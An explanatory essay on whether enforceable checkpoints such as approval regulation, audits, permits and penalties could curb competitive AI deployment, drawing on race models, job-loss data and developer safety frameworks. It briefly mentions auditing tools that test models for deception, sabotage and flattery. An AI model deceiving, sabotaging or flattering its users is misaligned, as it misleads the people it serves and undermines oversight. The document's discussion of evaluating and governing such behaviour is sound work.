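# Whether Enforceable Checkpoints Can Prevent Harmful AI Deployment

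## The claim that competition forces rapid AI deployment, and what a checkpoint would change

Deployment means moving an artificial intelligence (AI) system from development into use. A company can deploy a system by releasing it to the public or by having its own staff use it (internal deployment). Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Critics of the current pace fear that a hurried developer will release a model that helps criminals break into computer networks, misbehaves in ways nobody tested for, or displaces office workers faster than other employers can hire them.

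People can agree about how AI developers behave today but disagree about whether anyone could slow them down. According to the race argument, competition forces each developer to deploy before finishing its safety work, and society has to live with the disruption that follows. On this view, a public authority that could examine a system and keep it off the market would only give another developer the lead. According to what might be called the absent-oversight view, the race persists only because no outside body makes unsafe speed unprofitable or impossible, so such an authority would remove the reason to hurry.

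### What makes a checkpoint enforceable

A checkpoint, as used here, is a point at which an AI system must meet a stated condition to enter or stay in use. (Engineers also use the word for a saved copy of a partly trained model.) Companies can set checkpoints for themselves, but a checkpoint is enforceable only when somebody outside the company can detect a breach and then stop the system or impose a penalty. Enforcement is the use of that power.

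An audit, in which someone other than the people who built or run a system or company examines it against a stated standard, does less than an enforceable checkpoint. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside auditors to examine frontier developers regularly, with access to confidential information, but they say audits complement regulation and do not replace it. Auditors need meaningful standards to audit against, and companies need strong incentives to comply. Findings can still matter without enforcement. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American government AI institutes that found safety problems, which the developers fixed before release. But those developers were willing to act on the findings, and an enforceable checkpoint has to work on developers that are not.

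*Certified Safe* (2024) defines approval regulation, the strictest kind of checkpoint, as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has explicitly approved it based on experiments that show it to be safe. American regulators treat new drugs and new types of aircraft this way. The rule for drugs followed a mass poisoning in 1937, when the S.E. Massengill company shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine for strep throat that contained the poison diethylene glycol. The company's laboratory had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and nobody outside the company had reviewed those checks. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the shipments, but more than 100 people had died by the time they finished. Congress responded in 1938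 with a law that required companies to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug, but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse one. Congress extended the limit to 180 days and provided for clinical trials in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects.

From the drug case and the AI proposals one can put together a list of what an enforceable checkpoint needs:

1. A trigger, meaning the event or property that brings a system under the rule. It might be a public release, a quantity of computing power used in training, or a particular use such as screening job applicants. A trigger tied to public release misses internal deployment, and *Certified Safe* puts unsanctioned use inside the firm first among the five main difficulties of its own scheme.
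2. A standard, meaning what the system or the company has to show. Two more of those five difficulties lie here: writing requirements specific enough to demonstrate, and devising experiments that demonstrate them reliably.
3. An independent checker. The danger is capture, in which a checker comes to serve the interests of those it checks. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose financial ties, wait before moving between audit work and industry, and work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient one.
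4. A power to stop. The authority may issue permits, which a developer must obtain before deployment and which the authority can suspend or withdraw, or it may issue stop orders, which take a system already in use out of service.
5. A penalty for going round the checkpoint, large enough to matter given the odds of getting caught.
6. Coverage of all rivals. If only some companies take part, Brundage and colleagues warn, the responsible ones bear the cost and the public remains exposed to the industry's weakest links.

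A scheme can have most of these and still fail because it lacks one. For example, a demanding standard has no effect on a system that never triggers the checkpoint.

### The race argument

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the most sweeping version of the argument in *The future of AI is already written*. Writing for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, they compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. As evidence, they cite parallel developments in history. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same method of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. Before any contact with Europe, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency and a hereditary nobility.

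Nuclear power is the obvious counterexample to this claim, since regulation nearly ended it in the United States. Proponents of the claim answer that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal and gas could do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. They think AI resembles the weapons, so a country that declines it will quickly fall behind, and a developer's only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

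Officials and executives apply the same reasoning to safety. The US secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want it to do. Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote Hegseth in *The AI Race Isn't Real* in order to disagree with him. Abiri (2025) collects many more such statements in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, including one from Dario Amodei, the head of the developer Anthropic. Amodei warned Congress in 2023 of extraordinarily grave threats from AI within two or three years, and argued in the same testimony that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries.

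Put as a chain of steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The first developer to deploy a new capability gains a large advantage over the others.
2. Safety work takes time, so a developer that finishes it deploys later.
3. Rivals will deploy as early as they can, whatever this developer does.
4. A developer that waits therefore loses the advantage and spares the public nothing, because a rival's system, perhaps a more careless one, arrives anyway.
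5. Every developer can see this. So all of them deploy early, and a rule that slows one of them only changes who leads.

The history in the Mechanize essay supports the third step at most, and supports it more for invention than for use. The jet engine is another of the essay's examples. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each had one running by the spring of 1937, and it is hard to see who could have kept jet aircraft from existing. But a regulator could still set conditions on their use. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies each type of aircraft before it goes into service, and *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that there had been two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, at more than ten million flights a year.

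Barnett and colleagues write that "[d]elaying or regulating its use may be possible", but they think humans cannot forgo the technology entirely. A checkpoint would only delay deployment or set conditions on it, so their essay leaves the question of deployment open, even though it describes the future as already fixed. In *Technocalvinism*, a direct reply to the essay, Drago (2025) rejects this determinism and argues that people can choose to advance some technologies ahead of others.

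That leaves the competitive part of the argument, which does not depend on the Aztecs and is much harder to dismiss.

### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the competition mathematically, with n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from the range between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

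Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, while at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill counts. Cutting corners on safety gains a team little when µ is large but can decide the race when µ is small.

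Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Let one team shave its safety by a sliver, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. Against that, in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when gain and loss balance, and that happens at

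s = µ/(en),

or at total safety if µ is at least as large as en. Economists call such a resting point a Nash equilibrium: no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case where each team knows only its own capability and the case where every team knows everyone's. With µ set at 1, their formulas give the following risks of disaster.

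| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own only | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Danger rises with the number of teams and with the enmity between them throughout the table. The number of teams has a different effect at higher values of µ when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. The modellers were surprised to find that the race is always safest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions.

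Under the model, an auditor that published how far each developer had got could intensify the race it was meant to ease. Brundage and colleagues would give full reports to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. They propose this to protect sensitive information, but the risk of intensifying the race is a second reason to limit what is published.

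Armstrong and colleagues say their model is crude. It assumes a single race with a single winner, and teams that all agree on how bad a disaster would be, and it includes no authority. They suggest lowering the risk by building trust between teams, merging them, or steering research towards methods where recklessness gains little. An authority is easy to add to the model. If it charges every team an amount k for each unit of safety the team skips, whether the team wins or loses, the same balancing gives a safety level of s = µ(1/n + k)/e, where n is the number of teams. With µ and e both at 1, two teams reach total safety when k is 0.5, half the value of a success, and five teams reach it only when k is 0.8. So even in this model a charge can prevent the slide towards no safety, though total safety requires a larger charge as the number of teams grows.

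### Two developers and a regulator

The absent-oversight view depends on that last point, and a smaller invented example helps show the conditions it requires. Developers A and B each have a new model almost ready, and each can either finish its tests or ship early. The table shows what each earns, with A's figure first.

| | B tests | B ships early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 10, 10 | 3, 14 |
| A ships early | 14, 3 | 6, 6 |

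If B tests, A earns 14 by shipping and 10 by testing. If B ships, A earns 6 by shipping and 3 by testing. A earns more by shipping either way, so shipping is what game theorists call a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both ship and earn 6 each, though each would have earned 10 if both had tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it matches the race argument exactly, since both companies ship without being reckless because neither can improve the outcome alone.

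If a regulator detects an early release with probability p and imposes a penalty F, shipping early earns pF less on average. Against a rival that tests, shipping earns 14 − pF, which falls below the 10 from testing once pF exceeds 4. Against a rival that ships, it earns 6 − pF, which falls below the 3 from testing once pF exceeds 3. When pF is above 4, testing is the best choice whatever the rival does, so both developers test and earn 10 without having to trust each other. When pF is between 3 and 4, shipping is the better choice only against a rival that tests, so one developer may well break the rule while the other keeps it.

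The condition depends on p multiplied by F, so a smaller p requires a larger F. At p = 0.2 the penalty must exceed 20, which is more than the 14 a developer could earn by shipping alone. At p = 0.05 it must exceed 80. A company cannot pay more than it has, and legislators tend to cap fines. With a cap of 10, the regulator would need to catch more than 40% of breaches. Permits are attractive because anyone can see that a product is on sale without one, so p is close to 1 and a penalty a little above 4 is enough. Internal deployment is harder to deter because nobody outside the company sees it, so p may be very small.

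If the rule covers A but not B, B ships. A still tests, because testing against a rival that ships earns it 3, while shipping would now earn it 6 − pF, which is less than 2. A earned 6 before the rule, so it has a reason to lobby for repeal, and it can truthfully say that the rule has halved its earnings and raised its rival's to 14. It has a stronger reason to lobby for extending the rule to B, which would raise its own earnings to 10. Whether it does so presumably depends on whether the same legislature can regulate B, which it usually can't if B is abroad.

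In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a former US under secretary for science, thinks that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, for instance in lending or medical diagnosis, but doubts that they can restrain the development of increasingly capable models. The methods are published and the chips are on the market. A trained model is a file that anyone can copy in seconds, and inspectors have no equivalent of a uranium enrichment plant to visit. He expects that states will abandon limits that reduce their military advantage, and that the doctors, farmers and programmers who benefit from AI will not support restraint for long.

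His concession about use does not extend to the release of models. He thinks that requiring safety tests before release is unlikely to work, because the risks are too broad, the uses are too flexible and the technology changes too quickly. Instead of advance approval, he would have developers keep detailed records open to a government body that could require fixes before a problem became a public crisis. But he thinks this body would have less leverage than bank supervisors, who have it because a bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI developer that found its supervisor intolerable could relocate, spread its work across countries, or give its model away.

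The threat to relocate is less effective against a rule on deployment than against a rule on development. A developer that moves abroad will still want customers in the country it left, and that country can require the permit for sales there. Giving the model away is a more serious way around the rule. Once anybody can download a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, no stop order can undo the release. Brundage and colleagues design their audits for models whose weights the developer keeps to itself. For other models, any checkpoint would have to come before the weights are published.

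*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much specialists expect from intervention. It reports a Delphi study conducted with 272 experts in late 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous ratings and reasons. The 24 risks that experts rated included "competitive dynamics", meaning competition in which developers or states build and deploy AI rapidly for strategic or economic advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

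Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 on a five-point severity scale, tied for the highest score with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics by 2030 at 16.6% if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and at 7% if they took pragmatic, cost-effective measures. No other risk fell by more. With those measures, dangerous capabilities was still at 12%, as was weapons and cyberattacks, so the panel seems to have thought competitive dynamics one of the more manageable severe risks.

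The data support only a tentative conclusion. The study counts a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, along with a million deaths or damage to society on a comparable scale, so 16.6% is not an estimate of mass death. The 7% also cannot be used to forecast what checkpoints would achieve. Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk with a high rating has more room to fall. They also kept the description of the measures deliberately brief, so different experts may have pictured different policies, some with enforcement and some without.

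The experts' explanation of why the risk persists is nonetheless almost identical to the absent-oversight view. A developer that slows down for safety bears the whole competitive disadvantage, while the benefit goes to society at large. Without outside constraints, those most responsible for preventing harm have structural reasons not to act. The experts assigned that responsibility chiefly to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

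### Whether speed pays

The example with A and B assumes that each developer makes one choice, that both know the payoffs, that the tests work, and that the regulator is honest. It leaves out any harm to the public. Its most important assumptions are that a developer does best, at 14, by shipping while its rival tests, and does poorly, at 3, by testing while its rival ships. Critics of the race argument dispute those two figures, and some conclude that there was never much of a race to regulate.

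Abiri, a law professor, writes about countries, but his reasoning partly applies to companies. He argues that to justify giving up safety rules for speed, one has to believe that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that the rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first makes a country safer even after counting the dangers of hasty deployment. He rejects all three beliefs. Against the first, he cites a popular chatbot ranking in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025.

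Arbel and Tokson explain why leads might be so short. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering, and said little about how it had done it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Every competitor had learned from o1's release that the approach worked, which was the expensive part to discover. Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader that speeds up can make its followers faster too, and that the contest has no end point at which the leader wins.

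Arbel and Tokson consider the possibility that would most weaken their argument, which is that an AI system could become good enough to improve itself, so that a small lead compounds. They doubt this, citing diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity. This seems to be the step in their argument that later events are most likely to prove wrong. If AI systems come to do much of the work of AI research, a lead of a few months could give a far larger advantage than it did in 2024. Even a short lead may also be very profitable for a company. Arbel and Tokson reply that customers switch readily between models, which would lower the 14, though they acknowledge strong arguments on both sides.

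Abiri draws his evidence about the burden of rules from other industries. The FDA's median review of a new drug took 26.6 months before a 1992 law reformed the process, and about 9.9 months in the decade after a further reform in 2012. Britain's financial regulator set up a supervised trial scheme for new products that cut the time to authorisation by 40%. These figures show that a regulator with money and fixed deadlines can be much quicker than one without. But review still takes time, and ten months is long in a field where Abiri himself counts leads in months. He grants that bad rules do harm, citing the American banking reforms after the 2008 crisis, which added more than 50 billion dollars a year to banks' costs.

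Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, disputes the figures from the opposite political direction. He argues that competition has rewarded safety, and that the pressure to release new models has given developers strong reasons to build better tools for finding faults in them. His main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations designed to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery and similar behaviour, while a second model scores the results. Misbehaviour scores for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI fell sharply over 2025 even as the models grew more capable, though xAI's did not. If a well-behaved model sells better, testing should earn developers more than the table shows.

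This argument is partly right. Companies work on what they can measure, and customers do not want a model that lies to them. But the exception matters, because the safety of a race depends on its least careful entrant. A falling score is also weak evidence of what a developer would do if a test went badly a week before a planned launch, which is the situation a checkpoint exists for. Rinehart acknowledges that nothing guarantees the trend will hold at the next level of capability. Brundage and colleagues offer a way to combine his point with theirs. Buyers cannot easily tell a careful developer from one that only claims to be careful. Credible audits would let them, so competition could reward real safety more than it does now.

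Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, asks whether moving fast benefits even those who do it. She observes that the existence of a race does not prove that the incentives reward racing. Chess champions might play furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, but they would be making a mistake. She also compares the race to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, with nobody sure whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. This matters because people use the race to excuse imposing risks on others and giving up on coordination, and both excuses need the incentives to be what the racers claim.

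In an essay on restraining AI development, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, illustrates a version of this argument with numbers. He imagines a country that thinks the risk of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligent AI first and 60% if its competitor does. If the competitor is rushing, rushing looks right. But if the risk is 10% when neither rushes, a country whose competitor holds back would raise it to 50% by rushing alone, and the benefits of winning would have to be remarkable to justify that.

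Such a game has two stable outcomes, in which both sides rush or both hold back. Game theorists call it a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) describes relations between the United States and China in the same terms, with less attention to the exact payoffs. The example with A and B becomes a stag hunt if the 14 is replaced with a 9. Shipping early is then no longer the better choice against a rival that tests, so each developer will test if it is confident that the other will. This makes a regulator's task easier, because it can do much of its work by giving each company credible assurance that the other has not shipped. A pF just above 3 makes testing the best choice even for a company that expects its rival to ship early.

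The game that AI developers are playing probably depends on the type of harm. Carlsmith's numbers work because extinction would also kill the developer that races. When a hasty release costs other people their jobs, or lets a fraudster empty a stranger's bank account, the company that released the system bears little of the loss, and the original 14 looks about right. For these harms, the case for a penalty does not depend on Grace's argument.

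Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about rules within one country. He thinks it is reasonable to legally bar a company from proceeding with dangerous development until a neutral third party has certified that it meets clear safety standards. He finds the problem much harder between countries, since no international body has the powers a state has at home. He also warns that players act on the payoffs they believe they face. A player that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush whatever the others do, and would not want a general slowdown even if offered one. Trust between rivals won't restrain a company like that, but a penalty can, because the company faces pF whether or not it shares the regulator's view of the risk.

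## A forecast of disruption: the loss of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which published the interview, listed technology, finance, law and consulting among the professions at risk. Amodei said "could" and gave no probability, but his warning is a specific version of the disruption that is unavoidable according to the race argument.

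Axios also laid out how Amodei and others expected the job losses to happen. Developers keep improving their models. The US government, worried about losing ground to China, neither regulates AI nor warns the public, and most people pay little attention. Then, "almost overnight", business leaders notice how much they could save with AI and act at the same time. They stop creating new posts, then stop refilling old ones, and finally replace the staff they have. So the forecast depends at least as much on how fast employers adopt AI as on what AI can do. Amodei thought AI might go from helping workers to doing their jobs in a couple of years or less.

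The forecast also assumes that nobody in authority steps in. Amodei compared AI to a train that people can steer but cannot stop. He discussed remedies including public warnings, better data on how people use AI, retraining for workers, and a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue, none of which would keep an AI system out of use.

### Why employers might follow one another

An invented example shows how competition could produce the harm. An accounting firm pays a junior $60,000 a year for routine work worth about that much, so it trains the junior at almost no net cost. Then software can do the same work for $10,000 a year. A rival that switches to the software saves $50,000 a year on each job and can charge lower fees, so the firm loses clients if it keeps its juniors out of loyalty.

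The firm might still keep juniors as an investment, since it will need seniors later. Suppose a trained senior brings whichever firm employs them $80,000 more than they cost. If half of all trainees leave for a rival, the firm can expect only $40,000 back on the $50,000 it spends on each junior, so it stops hiring them. The firms as a group, though, would have gained $30,000 on each one. They are in a similar position to the two AI developers who both ship early, except that leaving a post empty breaks no rule. If cheaper accounts bring in many more clients, however, the firms may hire more people than before.

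*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this reasoning from jobs to institutions. It argues that governments and markets serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI takes over that work, people can still vote and choose what to buy, but their votes and purchases count for less, and those who control the new wealth can use it to shape politics and culture. According to the paper, this could happen without any single transformative advance in AI and without any AI system hostile to humans. Amodei made a similar point to Axios, saying that the balance of power in a democracy rests on ordinary people having leverage through the economic value they create.

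*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. A checkpoint is meant to interrupt that progress, but it is hard to say where to put one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as the product of many systems embedded in society, with no single culprit or defining event, and concludes that much of its management has to happen downstream.

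If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, investigators may be able to trace the harm to that model, and withdrawing it would prevent a repeat. But if ten thousand employers, using half a dozen different models, each leave two posts unfilled, twenty thousand jobs are gone and the loss can't be attributed to any one model. If one of the models were ordered off the market, its customers would switch to the others.

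### What payrolls and surveys show

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) updates a study first released in August 2025. It follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and compares employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

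Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11% between 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed occupations grew by about 4%.

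The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs more often. The declines clustered in occupations where people use Claude, Anthropic's model, to do tasks for them. Young workers' employment showed no such pattern in occupations where people use it mainly as an aid.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused any of this, and their own checks give reasons for caution. When they adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups halves, from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample it shrinks to 6 points, which could be due to chance. They argue that the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is best at the codified knowledge that colleges teach. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and then fallen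 back, but that reversal was complete by November 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years afterwards.

Perhaps more worryingly, the same gap between 2022 and 2024 was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national government survey. The survey figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. ADP's sample leans towards large firms and exposed occupations, so it may exaggerate what happened in the country as a whole.

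Other researchers attribute young graduates' trouble to causes other than AI. According to The Daily Upside, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, which makes beginners harder to train. The rise was modest, from 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar adjustment, the gap they had found shrank only from 18 points to 15.

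The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* blames a low rate of hiring across all industries, and notes that the information sector employs only 2.3% of young graduates. But exposure to AI depends more on occupation than on industry, since a hospital also employs bookkeepers, and the payroll gap persists when technology firms or computing jobs are excluded. It is harder to dismiss the institute's general point that when employers everywhere stop hiring, for whatever reason, people looking for a first job suffer most.

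Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find an effect on unemployment. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, and focused on June to August, when new graduates look for work. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was not significantly higher in the summer of 2026 than in the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the result.

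The two studies can both be right. A graduate who cannot find work as a financial analyst and takes a job in a shop reduces employment in the exposed occupations without adding to unemployment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss, so total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in their sample fell by only about 2%.

The official figures for young graduates are poor but not catastrophic. According to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), the New York Fed put unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 at 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026. It had been 3.6% in March 2019 and, on the New York Fed's own page, about 5.7% at the end of 2025. Of the graduates with jobs, 42.5% worked in occupations that do not usually require a degree. According to Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*,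 graduates lost their advantage over the average worker in early 2019, well before ChatGPT.

Overall unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, cautions that the rate fell that month because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. Those who left in November do not seem to have been frustrated job-seekers, because the number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job fell by 547,000 that month. Amodei repeated his warning in January, but in July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Fortune, 2026).

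His forecast runs until 2030, so none of this refutes it. But the entry-level job losses he forecasts would not be enough to cause the rise in unemployment he also forecasts. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them held jobs in the two most exposed groups in 2022. If half of those jobs vanished and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would rise by less than three percentage points. For unemployment to rise from 4% to 10%, experienced workers would have to lose jobs too, and the payroll data show no sign of that so far.

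### How fast employers adopt AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will take decades to spread through the economy. In their view, the forecasters confuse progress in AI methods with the much slower work of building products and getting organisations to use them. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors hardly showed in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign whole buildings around production lines before they gained much.

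Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old techniques. They describe a tool for detecting sepsis that the software company Epic sold to hospitals. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been flagging cases that doctors had already identified. Regulators often enforce caution in such areas, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite the FDA's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act.

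For ordinary work, they cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey is old for this field. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite later estimates that close to half of American workers use generative AI, but those estimates don't show how many hours they use it. Fairlie and Wu think 2026 may be the first year in which workplace use was widespread enough to have a detectable effect on new graduates. That would be more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, which is slow by Amodei's standards. The steady level of overall employment is also consistent with slow adoption.

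If AI caused the gap among young workers, that gap fits less well with slow adoption. Hiring may be an exception because a manager who expects AI to do the work soon can leave a post empty immediately, while reorganising an office takes years. Axios reported in 2025 that executives were discussing whether to pause job listings until they knew whether AI could do the job better, and that before filling a job, its own managers had to explain why AI would not be doing it. Beginners could therefore lose their chance of a job well before AI has taken over the work.

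Regulation also does little to slow AI in most of the jobs Amodei had in mind. A hospital may need a regulator's clearance for a diagnostic device, but no company needs permission to have software draft a sales pitch or reconcile invoices. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge substantial job losses among copywriters and translators, whose work rarely needs official approval.

### Which checkpoints could reach job loss

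In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and harms arise when people use AI, so institutions can shape the result at many points. A safety test before release is a poor way to protect jobs. Testers can find out whether a model will deceive its user or help design a weapon, but not how many people employers will hire, because the same model can replace a clerk in one office and assist a clerk in another. A model that passes may even be worse for clerks, since employers will trust it with more of the work.

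Connecticut's requirement applies later, when employers give notice of layoffs. It is part of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) and took effect on 1 October. The law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that federal law already requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of certain plant closings and mass layoffs. In Connecticut, that notice must now also state whether the job cuts are "related" to AI or another new technology the employer has introduced. A legal analysis on Mondaq says the attorney general can enforce the law under the state's unfair trade practices act.

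So someone outside the company can impose a penalty, but only for failing to answer a question properly. The provision sets no standard for layoffs, so an employer can answer yes and go ahead with them. The employer also decides what counts as "related", and others would struggle to prove that a no was false. A yes is ambiguous too, because it might refer to machinery such as a new conveyor belt rather than AI.

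A bigger problem is that layoffs trigger the notices. If the payroll study is right, young people are losing out because firms do not hire them, and a company that stops recruiting graduates has no layoff to report. The notices will give the state's labour department some information it lacked, but requiring large employers to report new hires by age and occupation would capture the harm better. Payroll companies already hold much of that data.

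Limits on particular uses come closer to an enforceable checkpoint. For example, a state could bar clinics from issuing a diagnosis, or insurers from rejecting a claim, unless a qualified person made the decision. The rule would bind every competitor in the local market, so an employer that kept its staff would no longer lose business to one that didn't. A clinic also can't easily move abroad and keep treating the same patients.

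But rules like these exist to protect patients and policyholders. They protect jobs only as a side effect, and may not protect entry-level ones. If an experienced professional has to approve every decision, that professional keeps their job, but the junior who used to prepare the file may still lose theirs. To cover ordinary office work, legislators would have to decide how much drafting or bookkeeping a machine may do. Customers would have to go without the cheaper service, though many could buy it from a supplier in another state or country.

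Amodei's proposed tax applies to all uses of AI, so no one would have to decide which uses to forbid. It could raise money for people who lose out, but it would not prevent the loss of jobs, because it would hardly affect employers' hiring decisions. If AI companies passed on the whole 3%, the accounting firm would pay an extra $300 for its $10,000 of software and would still save almost $50,000 on each junior it did not hire.

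## Safety checks that AI companies impose on themselves

Developers of frontier models run their own checks, which focus on catastrophes rather than job losses. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing its models and limiting severe risks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks over the following months. Unlike most regulation, a framework can apply to a model that hasn't been released. The people who apply it also know the model better than an inspector would, but they work for the company that wants to release it.

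### How a framework works as a checkpoint

A framework has four parts: a capability threshold, a test for it, a set of required safeguards, and a promise not to proceed without them. In Anthropic's original policy, one threshold concerned the ability to help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic tested its models for that ability. If a model had it, the company had to adopt stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3. These included stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, and separate programs, called classifiers, that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones.

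Anthropic's promise to pause development gave the rest of its safety policy force. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, in which Anthropic said its system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the promise covered deployment as well as development.

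OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed the same pattern with two thresholds. In the April 2025 version, a model had "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open up new ones. OpenAI tracked three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A High model needed adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needed them during development too. A group of OpenAI staff reviewed the evidence and advised the company's leadership, which made the decisions.

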